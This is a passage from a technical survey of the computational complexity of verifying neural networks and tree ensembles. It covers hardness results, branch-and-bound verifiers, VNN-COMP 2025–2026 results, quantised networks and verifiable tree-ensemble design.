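Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), they showed that at fixed depth no algorithm runs in time f(d) · N^o(d), where d is the input dimension and N is the length of the network's description. Under the same assumption, they gave a similar bound for depth when d is fixed. Their W-hardness results did not rely on ETH.

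The reduction from clique keeps the number of inputs close to k, so the bound for d can rest instead on the assumption that clique has no f(k) · n^o(k)-time algorithm. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, makes this assumption explicitly and obtains the same kind of bound for testing whether a given point is a local minimum of a piecewise linear function with d inputs. This problem is also W[1]-hard in d, in the sense that finding a nearby lower point is hard. So even with a candidate for the worst input, it can still be hard to confirm that no neighbouring input is worse.

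Assuming only FPT ≠ W[1] does not rule out a running time such as N^√d. Froese and colleagues also leave open whether the exponent can be reduced by a constant factor. For 100 units and ten inputs, n^d is 10^20, and halving the exponent would reduce this to 10^10.

### The same question about zonotopes

Two-layer positivity has an exact counterpart in the geometry of zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points we can get by multiplying each vector in a list by a number between 0 and 1 and adding the results. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and a single vector gives a line segment.

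We can rescale the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases so that every hidden unit is either added to the output or subtracted from it. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope of the added units' weight vectors and Z⁻ that of the subtracted units'. For any input x, the maximum of y·x over points y in Z⁺ is the sum of max(0, w·x) over the added units' weight vectors w, because the maximum includes each w in full when w·x is positive and omits it when w·x is negative. The same holds for Z⁻ and the subtracted units, so the network's output at x is the maximum over Z⁺ minus the maximum over Z⁻. This difference is positive for some x exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

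For example, the output max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is never positive, because the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies inside the unit square. If we replace x₁ + x₂ with 2x₁ + x₂, the segment ends at (2, 1), outside the square, and the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1.

Adding one input removes the biases from the clique construction, so deciding that one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard in the dimension. This also matters in control engineering, where engineers use zonotopes to describe the states a system might reach and then have to show that those states lie inside a safe set. The standard method lists the roughly n^(d−1) corners of the inner zonotope and tests each one.

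### Lipschitz constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. A checker can use this constant to cover many inputs at once. Suppose the speed limit is 0.5 and a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 2 chooses a speed of 0.3 for some reading. The reading would have to change by at least 0.1 for the speed to reach the limit, so every reading less than 0.1 away is safe.

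The network is linear on each region, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all regions. Enumerating the regions finds this constant in time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial. Froese and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard, and W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d, for every usual distance measure.

With three layers, even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. If we pass the output of the clique network through one more ReLU unit, the result is zero everywhere when no clique exists, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. If a clique exists, the constant is positive. We could therefore use even an estimate guaranteed only to be within a factor of a million to determine whether a clique exists.

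### Networks with a convex output

Input-convex networks avoid some of these problems. All their weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Finding the lowest output then takes polynomial time, whatever the input dimension and depth.

This is enough for some safety constraints. A speed that rises with the distance to an obstacle and then levels off is concave, so a network could compute its negative as a convex function. The speed stays below 0.5 exactly when the network's lowest output on X is above −0.5. If the speed itself were convex, its highest value on a box would be at one of the 2^d corners, and the checker would have to evaluate them all. There are 16 corners for the robot's four readings and 2^3072 for the image classifier.

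The difficulty of computing the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network depends on how we measure changes in the input:

| Size of an input change | What the checker computes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all inputs | 2d linear programs | polynomial |
| Largest change to any one input | 2^d linear programs | FPT in d |
| Ordinary straight-line distance | maximum over up to about n^(d−1) slopes, for two layers | W[1]-hard in d |

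For five inputs, the cases in the first two rows require 10 and 32 linear programs, respectively. Several independent proofs of the result in the last row appeared in 2026, one of them from a pipeline of AI agents. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends that result to the distances between those in the first two rows (the L_p norms for rational p strictly between 1 and infinity).

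Two-layer input-convex networks do allow FPT approximation. The slopes of such a network are the corners of a zonotope, so the task is to find the corner farthest from the origin. Froese and colleagues replace the n vectors that generate the zonotope with about d log d / ε² new ones that generate nearly the same shape. They then check every corner of the new zonotope, and the number of corners does not depend on n. With high probability, the answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true maximum.

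A small chance of underestimating the constant is a drawback in a safety proof. Das and colleagues describe a deterministic method by Cao, Qi and Wang, whose running time includes the factor (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). Its answer is at least 1 − ε times the true constant, so dividing it by 1 − ε gives a guaranteed upper limit. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% multiplies the running-time factor by 100 with five inputs and by 10^10 with 21. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that, unless FPT = W[1], some such link between accuracy and dimension is unavoidable, because no deterministic method runs in time equal to a function of d times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε.

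### Injectivity

If a hidden layer maps two different readings to the same values, every later layer also produces the same values for both. The FPT algorithm for detecting this works because it does not need to visit every region.

A layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the units that are on span all d dimensions. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues searches for a region where they do not. It keeps a list of units assumed to be on and looks for an input that switches off every unit whose weights would add a new direction to the list. If it finds one, the layer is not injective. Otherwise, at least one of those units is on at every remaining input. By Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, some d + 1 of those units always include one that is on, so the algorithm branches on which of the d + 1 it is. Every branch adds a new direction,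 so the list spans the whole space after at most d levels, which gives the bound of about (d + 1)^d branches, or 625 for the robot's first layer.

Positivity has no comparable stopping rule, because every unit that is on contributes to the output, including those whose weights add no new direction.

Injectivity also becomes hard to decide with more depth. From a network f, we can build another with one extra input t and one extra output. Where f(x) is zero or negative, the extra output rises steadily with t. Where f(x) is positive, it rises, falls and rises again, so two values of t give the same result. The new network is injective exactly when f is never positive. If f has two layers, the new network has three, so deciding that a three-layer network is not injective is W[1]-hard in d.

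### Two-level lattice networks

An engineer can also choose an architecture whose regions are easy to find. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies two-level lattice networks, which combine N linear functions by taking the minimum within each of several groups and then the maximum of those minimums. The robot's speed could be computed this way. One group might contain three speed limits, one based on obstacle distance, one based on aisle width, and one fixed, and taking the minimum would select the strictest.

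The relevant hyperplanes are where two of the N functions are equal, so there are at most N(N − 1)/2 of them. Within each region between these hyperplanes, the order of the N functions from smallest to largest stays the same, so the same function supplies the output throughout. The checker can read the hyperplanes directly from the weights and solve a linear program for each region. If the input and output dimensions and the constraints are fixed, this takes polynomial time in the size of the network, as it does for ordinary two-layer networks. For lattice networks with one output, the main factor in the running time is N^(2d+3).

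Ferlez and Shoukry tested their program on random networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions, and its running time grew polynomially, as predicted. 64 functions give 2,016 hyperplanes, which divide the input space into at most about two million regions. With five inputs, 2,016 hyperplanes could make about 2.8 × 10^14 regions.

Another experiment tested whether a system run by a controller, starting in a given set of states, is still in that set after one step. All the randomly generated examples failed this test, so the program could usually stop early at a counterexample. Its running times are therefore a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

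Lattice networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, including those computed by deep ReLU networks. But some deep networks have exponentially many different linear pieces, and the lattice needs a separate linear function for each. Verification still takes time polynomial in the size of the lattice network, but that network is exponentially larger than the original.

### Do real data have a low dimension?

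If real images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the effective d of an image classifier might seem small enough for enumeration.

For some sets X, a few coordinates are enough. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier still recognises a person in one particular photo as fog thickens. If we model fog by blending each pixel with white, the fraction of white, z, determines the whole image. Each pixel is a linear function of z, so we can substitute these functions into the first layer and get a network with one input. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, this network has at most 101² = 10,201 regions, even though the original classifier has 3,072 inputs.

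Most of the variation in real images is nonlinear. Turning a head or moving a lamp changes the pixels along a curved surface. One could train a generator, a second network that turns a few coordinates into images, and verify the two networks as one. This lowers d but adds the generator's layers to ℓ. The hardness proof for a single input shows that extra layers can keep verification hard even when d is 1. In that proof, the network's first layers turn one number into k digits, tracing a curve through k-dimensional space. The remaining layers form a network of fixed depth with k inputs, and checking it only on this one-dimensional curve is NP-hard.

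Under the assumption, images lie near the surface, not exactly on it, so X has to include a small margin in every direction to allow for camera noise. X then contains an open set in all d dimensions. Restricting X to such a thin layer does not avoid the hardness. In a two-layer network without biases, scaling an input up or down scales the output by the same factor, so if any input gives a positive output, some input arbitrarily close to the origin does too. Suitable biases can move the origin to any point inside X. This reduces positivity to verification on X with the same number of inputs, so finding a violation is still W[1]-hard in d for a box of any size.

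Without the margin, the checker's proof covers only images exactly on the surface. Changing a few pixels can move an image off the surface, where the proof does not apply.

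## Undecided neurons, weight precision and random noise

A ReLU unit makes verification harder only if it can be on for some inputs in the set X being checked and off for others. Such a unit is undecided (called "unstable" in the literature). A camera controller may have thousands of input variables, but if X contains only small changes to one image, most of its hidden units may stay on or stay off for every image in X. Verification tools focus most on reducing the number of undecided units, u.

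### One linear program for each combination

Once we fix each undecided unit as on or off, the network is linear, as it is within a single region of its input space. A single linear program can then decide whether any input in X produces that combination of states and violates the constraint. The program requires each unit's input z to satisfy z ≥ 0 if the unit is fixed as on and z ≤ 0 if it is fixed as off. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that, for the same reason, the on-off pattern of a violating input is a short certificate for verification with exact arithmetic.

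There are at most 2^u combinations, so verification takes 2^u times a polynomial and is FPT in u, however many inputs and layers the network has. At a millisecond per linear program, u = 20 requires about a million programs and takes 17 minutes, while u = 60 requires about 10^18 programs and would take 36 million years. The robot's controller has only 20 hidden units, so verifying it would take at most about 17 minutes.

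A much smaller exponent is unlikely in general, because CNF-SAT reduces to network verification. For a formula with v variables and clauses of any length, we give each variable an input x between 0 and 1 and a unit max(0, 2x − 1), from which the network can compute |2x − 1|. This equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1. Each clause becomes a linear condition on X, such as x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. The sum of the v absolute values can then reach v exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the network has only v undecided units. An algorithm that verified networks in time 2^(0.99u) would solve CNF-SAT faster than any known method, and one that took 2^o(u), with a computable cutoff, would make clique fixed-parameter tractable.

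### Bounding a small network by hand

Finding the exact value of u is itself a verification problem, because it means deciding whether each unit's input can take both positive and negative values on X. Tools instead compute lower and upper bounds on each z and treat the unit as undecided if the bounds have opposite signs, so tighter bounds give a smaller u.

Suppose a network sets the robot's speed from the weight of its load, x₁, and the narrowness of the aisle, x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has five hidden units in two layers:

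- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₄ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)
- h₅ = max(0, 0.4 + 0.2(h₁ + h₂ − h₃))

The speed is h₄ + h₅, and it must stay below 0.5 for all inputs. The five units have 32 on-off combinations.

The simplest method, interval propagation, finds the smallest and largest value of each unit in turn. The inputs of h₁ and h₂ range from −1 to 1, so both units are undecided. The input of h₃ is never negative, so h₃ is always on. In the second layer, the input of h₄ appears to range from −1.5 to 0.5, and that of h₅ from 0 to 0.8. This leaves three undecided units and an upper bound of 1.3 on the speed.

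That bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1. Linear bound propagation tracks such dependencies by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. Between z = −1 and z = 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, and their sum is at most 1. The input of h₄ is therefore at most −0.5, so h₄ is always off. Two undecided units remain, and the speed is at most 0.4 + 0.2(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is at most 0.6.

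To get the bound below 0.5, we split on h₁. If h₁ is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so h₂ must be off and the speed is 0.4 − 0.4x₂. If h₁ is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂, so the speed is 0.4 − 0.4x₁. The speed is at most 0.4 either way, so the proof needs only these two cases instead of 32.

A smaller X can make even this split unnecessary. If the load is at most 0.3 and the narrowness is at least 0.5, h₁ is always off and h₂ is always on, so solving one linear program is enough.

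### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate this procedure as branch and bound. They keep a list of open cases and compute a bound on the output for each. If the bound satisfies the constraint, they close the case without checking the combinations of its unsplit units separately. Otherwise they split the case on another undecided unit. For networks with few inputs, they may instead divide X into smaller boxes. In the worst case, they still go through all 2^u combinations.

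The split on h₁ worked well because it also determined h₂. Many verifiers miss such consequences because updating the bounds of every hidden unit after every split takes too long. They keep the hidden units' initial bounds and improve only the bounds on the output. In the example, h₂ would still count as undecided after the split, the bound on the speed would be exactly 0.5, and the verifier would have to split again.

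*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives a fast way to make these updates. Each split adds a linear condition on the inputs, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, and the method finds the largest or smallest value of another unit's linear bound under that condition. With a box of inputs and one condition, this is a knapsack problem that allows fractions of items, so it can be solved by sorting the items by their ratio of value to weight. For several conditions, the method adjusts one at a time. The method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

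A version that needs less computation uses each condition only to shrink the box of inputs. The condition x₁ ≥ x₂ would not shrink the box, because each input can still be anything from 0 to 1. When a condition does shrink it, one update improves the bounds throughout the network. Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of cases by 96% on some benchmarks.

Some undecided units in the last hidden layer do not need to be split. Suppose we want the highest speed and a unit's output a has a negative weight. The linear program only needs the conditions a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, because any larger value of a would lower the speed, so the optimal a is max(0, z). Only units with positive weights need two cases. For the lowest speed, the signs are reversed. With 40 undecided units in that layer, half of each sign, finding either speed involves about a million combinations of cases instead of a trillion.

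In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) build a verifier on this observation. It treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last, which gives tighter bounds and leaves fewer undecided units in later layers. It had up to 40% fewer timeouts than β-CROWN, an established branch-and-bound method. Xu and colleagues also conclude that, if P ≠ NP, the encoding needs one yes-or-no variable for each undecided unit in earlier layers. This does not establish a bound on all algorithms, since P ≠ NP alone would not rule out one that runs in time 2^(u/2).

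### What the verification competitions solved

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verification tools on hardware of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of questions about one or more networks, normally with at most six hours of computing time in total. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered the competition, which had 25 benchmarks, and one later withdrew. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor and includes the method of Zhou and colleagues.

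α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

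| Networks | Parameters | Time per question | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |
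| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 |

ACAS Xu shows that a real case can be much easier than the worst case. By the earlier bound, its networks could have about 10^38 linear regions. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check. Three tools can now resolve all 186 questions, many in a few seconds.

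The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for it. In some of those problems only one pixel can vary, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLU that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs checking, because the next best tool proved only 123, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

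One benchmark changes the number of undecided units without changing what the network computes. For example, a unit that is always on and outputs z can be replaced with max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z) + c, which also equals z. If c lies inside the range of z, this turns one decided unit into two undecided ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who created the benchmark, used such changes to make old questions harder. The two leading tools still answered all 120 questions, but PyRAT, which came third overall, answered only 94. An engineer could apply the idea in reverse to simplify a network before verifying it.

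SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branching adds. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmark creators had removed questions that bound propagation alone could settle.

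Proofs are also harder to trust than counterexamples. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but the tools do not have to supply a proof that another program can check. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and gains ten for a correct one, but the organisers can only penalise a false claim of safety if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

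### Training for fewer undecided neurons

Training can make a network easier to verify. In 2019 Kai Xiao and colleagues added a training penalty for undecided units, those whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. A more common method sends a box of inputs through the network during training and penalises the worst output that the bounds allow. This rewards tight bounds, and so tends to reduce u as well.

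The method reduces accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories. Kaulen then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no small change to the pixels could alter a correct answer. The limit on the change to each pixel was either 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.

| Pixel change | Network | Correct | Correct and proven | Timed out |
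|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | ordinary width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | ordinary width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training against the larger image changes produced networks for which α,β-CROWN could nearly always reach a definite answer, but these networks misclassified more than 40% of the original images. Good classifiers not trained against such changes misclassify less than 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

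For the smaller changes, the wide network is more accurate but has a lower proven score. It may still be more robust. If every image that timed out were safe, its score would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the other network. Finding out would require finishing the verification, and the wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computing time. The competition included 60 questions about networks from this study, 36 of them chosen because they had previously timed out or taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60.

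### Why fewer bits do not help

A quantised network stores its weights and does its arithmetic with only a few bits per number. If it also has few inputs, a checker can try every combination of input values, but low weight precision alone does not make verification tractable.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying a quantised network is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because a violating input is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network. To prove hardness, they translate 3-SAT into a network whose weights and biases are mostly simple numbers such as 0, ½ and 1. One unit adds up the results for n clauses, so the arithmetic needs about log n bits for whole numbers, or ten bits for 1,000 clauses. A deeper network could keep these sums small too by combining the clauses two at a time. So verification is NP-hard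 even at constant weight precision and has no XP algorithm in this parameter unless P = NP.

Low precision helped with budgets because it limited the number of different running totals, and routes that reached the same state with the same total could share a table entry. A hidden unit also computes a total, but a layer of n units computes n totals from the same inputs, each with different weights. Two partly chosen inputs can share an entry only if all n totals agree. The units therefore act like separate budgets, and the table can grow exponentially with n. If each total has 1,000 possible values, the table has 1,000 entries for one unit but could have 10^30 for a layer of ten.

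Specifications in bit-vector logic can make the problem harder because they can refer to individual bits. For example, a specification might require the last bit of the speed to be 0. The allowed speeds are then separate points, which a set of linear constraints cannot describe. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that verification with such specifications is PSPACE-hard, and many readers concluded that quantisation itself makes verification harder.

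Alsmann and colleagues show that this conclusion is wrong. If the network is already quantised, verification is NP-complete even with bit-vector specifications. The PSPACE-hardness result concerns dynamic quantisation, where the network comes with exact weights and the number of bits to use is given separately. The number one million takes only seven digits to write, so a violating input may be far longer than the problem's description, in which case it is not a short certificate.

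| Form of the network | Linear constraints | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME allows certificates of exponential length. In floating-point arithmetic with a constant number of exponent bits, the bit-vector problem is PSPACE-complete again. The complexity rises from NP to PSPACE only when the specification is bit-level and the number of bits can be exponentially larger than the length of its description. Ordinary hardware uses 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, so the first row is relevant to most engineers.

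Precision still matters for whether a proof is correct. Most tools model the network in real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, which can invalidate a proof when the output is very close to the limit. The 2026 competition faced the same problem, so a counterexample counted in full only if it broke the constraint with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network. If it missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

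### Binarised networks and decision diagrams

In a fully binarised network, every weight and signal is +1 or −1. Each unit counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi, among others, have verified such networks by compiling them into decision diagrams. To evaluate a decision diagram, one checks the input bits in a fixed order and follows one of two arrows from each node until reaching "true" or "false". Two nodes can merge if the remaining bits affect the answer in the same way from both.

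For a single unit with 100 inputs, about 5,000 nodes are enough, because each node only has to record how many inputs have matched so far. The checker builds a diagram in which every violation leads to "true", then looks for a path to "true". It can also count the violating inputs. Both the search and the count take time proportional to the size of the diagram.

Building the diagram is the hard part, because a diagram for several units may have to record a separate count for each. With 100 inputs, three units have about a million combinations of counts, and ten have about 10^20. Merging may remove most of these combinations, but it isn't guaranteed to. The size of the finished diagram is therefore a good parameter only for networks whose diagrams turn out to be small.

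The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition have between 2,700 and 12,000 inputs, and no tool proved any of them safe on any question. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, so a proof was possible for at most nine.

### Does random noise make verification easy?

The networks in hardness proofs encode formulas and cliques, which nobody trains real networks to do, so we may learn little about real networks from these proofs. The competition gives this objection some support, since the best tools solve most problems about trained networks. They also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark made from random 3-SAT formulas, though those formulas had at most 100 variables. But the benchmarks' creators choose networks and time limits that give the tools a reasonable chance, so the benchmarks are not a random sample of real networks.

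A more precise form of the objection is that hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which small random changes would destroy. Something similar is true of the simplex method for linear programming. It takes exponential time on contrived inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little random noise to any input makes its expected time polynomial. Analyzing an algorithm this way is called smoothed analysis.

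*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise does not have the same effect here. An adversary picks a network, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is then added to every weight and bias. If some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Few theorists believe that NP is contained in BPP, and the refutation of ETH did not change that. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per unit.

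The construction turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with four units per clause. Each variable is an input x between 0 and 1. The literal "x" has the value x and "not x" has the value 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r, the network computes

⅔ · [max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, r − ½)] − max(0, (p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

Suppose every input is 0 or 1. If one literal is true, the first part is ⅓ and the second is 0. Each further true literal adds ⅓ to both parts, so a satisfied clause always contributes ⅓. An unsatisfied clause contributes 0. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearest whole number never lowers the network's output, so the highest possible output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies.

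If even the best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied, the maximum output drops by only ⅓, and noise in thousands of weights could hide that difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. With 1,000 clauses, the highest output is about 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second, so a limit of about 317 lies halfway between them. The noise shifts the output by less than 10 on average, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

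Numerical experiments show the same effect. With much larger noise of 0.042, one block of 32 units kept the correct answer in about 70% of trials, and a network of 128 such blocks did so in 99%. When only one block contained an unsatisfied clause, the network tolerated less noise as the number of blocks grew.

All 4m units in the construction are undecided, and noise this small almost certainly leaves them so. The theorem is therefore compatible with fast verification when u is small. Soltanalian also says the theorem does not rule out polynomial algorithms for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a monotone output, a special architecture or safety margins that result from training. The noise does not affect X or the output limit, and it is small compared with typical weights in the construction, which lie between about 0.3 and 1. The theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier will take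 on a trained network, but it implies that random-looking weights are not enough to explain why some trained networks are easy to verify.

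## Designing AI systems that can be checked

An engineer who wants a proof about a network usually has to plan for one, because random-looking weights do not make a network easy to verify. Engineers can choose some of the parameters covered so far. Training can leave fewer neurons undecided, an input-convex architecture makes some bounds easy to compute, and a shield requires a proof about a small table instead of a whole policy. Each of these choices either reduces accuracy or restricts what the system may do. For ensembles of decision trees, researchers have measured the tradeoff for a single training rule that makes an NP-complete check fast.

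### Tree ensembles with separated thresholds

A decision tree classifies an input by applying tests, such as whether feature 1 is at most 10, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. An ensemble combines many trees, for example by majority vote. If an ensemble filters spam or malware, its users want to know whether a sender could change the classification by altering each feature by at most k.

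For a single decision tree, it is easy to check whether an attacker can change the answer by slightly changing the input. The checker visits every leaf with a different answer and works out how large a change would lead there. For ensembles the problem is NP-complete, because changes that flip different trees can conflict. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17. If the feature's value is 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2, lowering it can flip the tree with threshold 10 and raising it can flip the tree with threshold 12, but no value flips both, so the majority stands. A checker that only counted the trees an attacker could flip would report an attack that doesn't work.

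Calzavara and colleagues prevent such conflicts with what they call a large-spread ensemble, in which thresholds for the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. A change of at most k to a feature can then cross its thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and an attacker can combine them freely. The checker finds the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts the trees from smallest change to largest, and tests whether the changes for the first majority of trees (51 out of 101) together fit within the attacker's limit. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + m log m) time.

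Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees from an ordinary forest broke the rule, apparently because many trees reuse the same thresholds for a few important features. Picking a compatible subset of a given size is also NP-hard. Their training method therefore picks trees with few clashes and moves the clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. This heuristic sometimes fails, but it is good enough because anyone can quickly check that the final thresholds are far enough apart.

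The table shows their results for ensembles of 101 trees and the largest changes they tested. An ensemble is robust on an input if it gives the correct answer under every allowed change.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: T-shirt or dress | 96% | 92% | about 51% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits: 2 or 6 | 99% | 99% | about 67% | 94% |
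| Malware detection | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam detection | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The rule doesn't raise the error rate on the digits, but on malware the rate rises from 2% to 12%. On spam, the rule lowers accuracy by nine points and improves robustness by only one, which is a poor trade unless the proof itself is very valuable.

Verification is much faster, though. The verifier for large-spread ensembles checked the whole digit test set in 129 seconds. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary ensembles, took more than six hours with a limit of two minutes per image and left 168 images undecided. Nearly all of them were still undecided after ten minutes each.

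Boosted ensembles, such as XGBoost and LightGBM models, add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. When trees vote, every flipped tree counts the same, so an attacker should flip the ones that need the smallest input changes. With scores, a small change may shift the total only slightly while a larger one shifts it a lot, so choosing among them is a knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the large-spread rule still gives a linear-time check if the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately. If the limit applies to the total change, the check is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The running time of the paper's algorithm for that case depends on the size of the numbers, as in the robot's budget calculations, so rounding helps here too. If the checker rounds the size of each change down and the attacker's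 limit up, it misses no attack but may raise some false alarms.

### Which models can explain their decisions

A related design question is whether a model's decisions will be easy to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies several kinds of explanation. A local abductive explanation is a set of an input's features that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other features are. A local contrastive explanation is a set of features one could change to get a different answer. A global abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees a certain answer for every input that has them.

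Checking a global abductive explanation is the same problem as verifying a constraint. For example, the constraint "if a person is in the aisle, the robot stops" holds exactly when the value "person in the aisle" is a global abductive explanation for "stop".

The next table lists the main results. An explanation is irreducible if nothing can be dropped from it, although a different, smaller explanation may exist.

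| Model | Wanted | Parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | irreducible explanation | none needed | polynomial |
| One tree | smallest explanation | explanation size | XP and W[1]-hard; polynomial for local contrastive |
| Ensemble of trees | irreducible explanation | number of trees | XP, and not FPT unless FPT = W[1] |
| Ensemble of trees | smallest explanation | number of trees and size of the largest | FPT |
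| Rule lists or rule sets, alone or in ensembles | smallest explanation | number of lists or sets and number of rules in each | FPT |
| One rule list or rule set | smallest explanation | explanation size | coNP-hard at a constant size; W[2]-hard for local contrastive |

For decision trees, the number of leaves with the less common output can replace tree size as a parameter. A tree with 500 leaves, only three of which output "stop", therefore counts as small.

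Rule lists are harder to check than single trees, even though people often choose them for readability. Deciding whether a set of rules gives the same answer for every input is coNP-hard even when each rule tests only three features, and many explanation problems include this problem as a special case. Rychlicki (2026), in *Parameterized complexity in graph theory, logic and machine learning*, extends the analysis to decision diagrams and finds tractable cases when parameters such as explanation size and model width are small.

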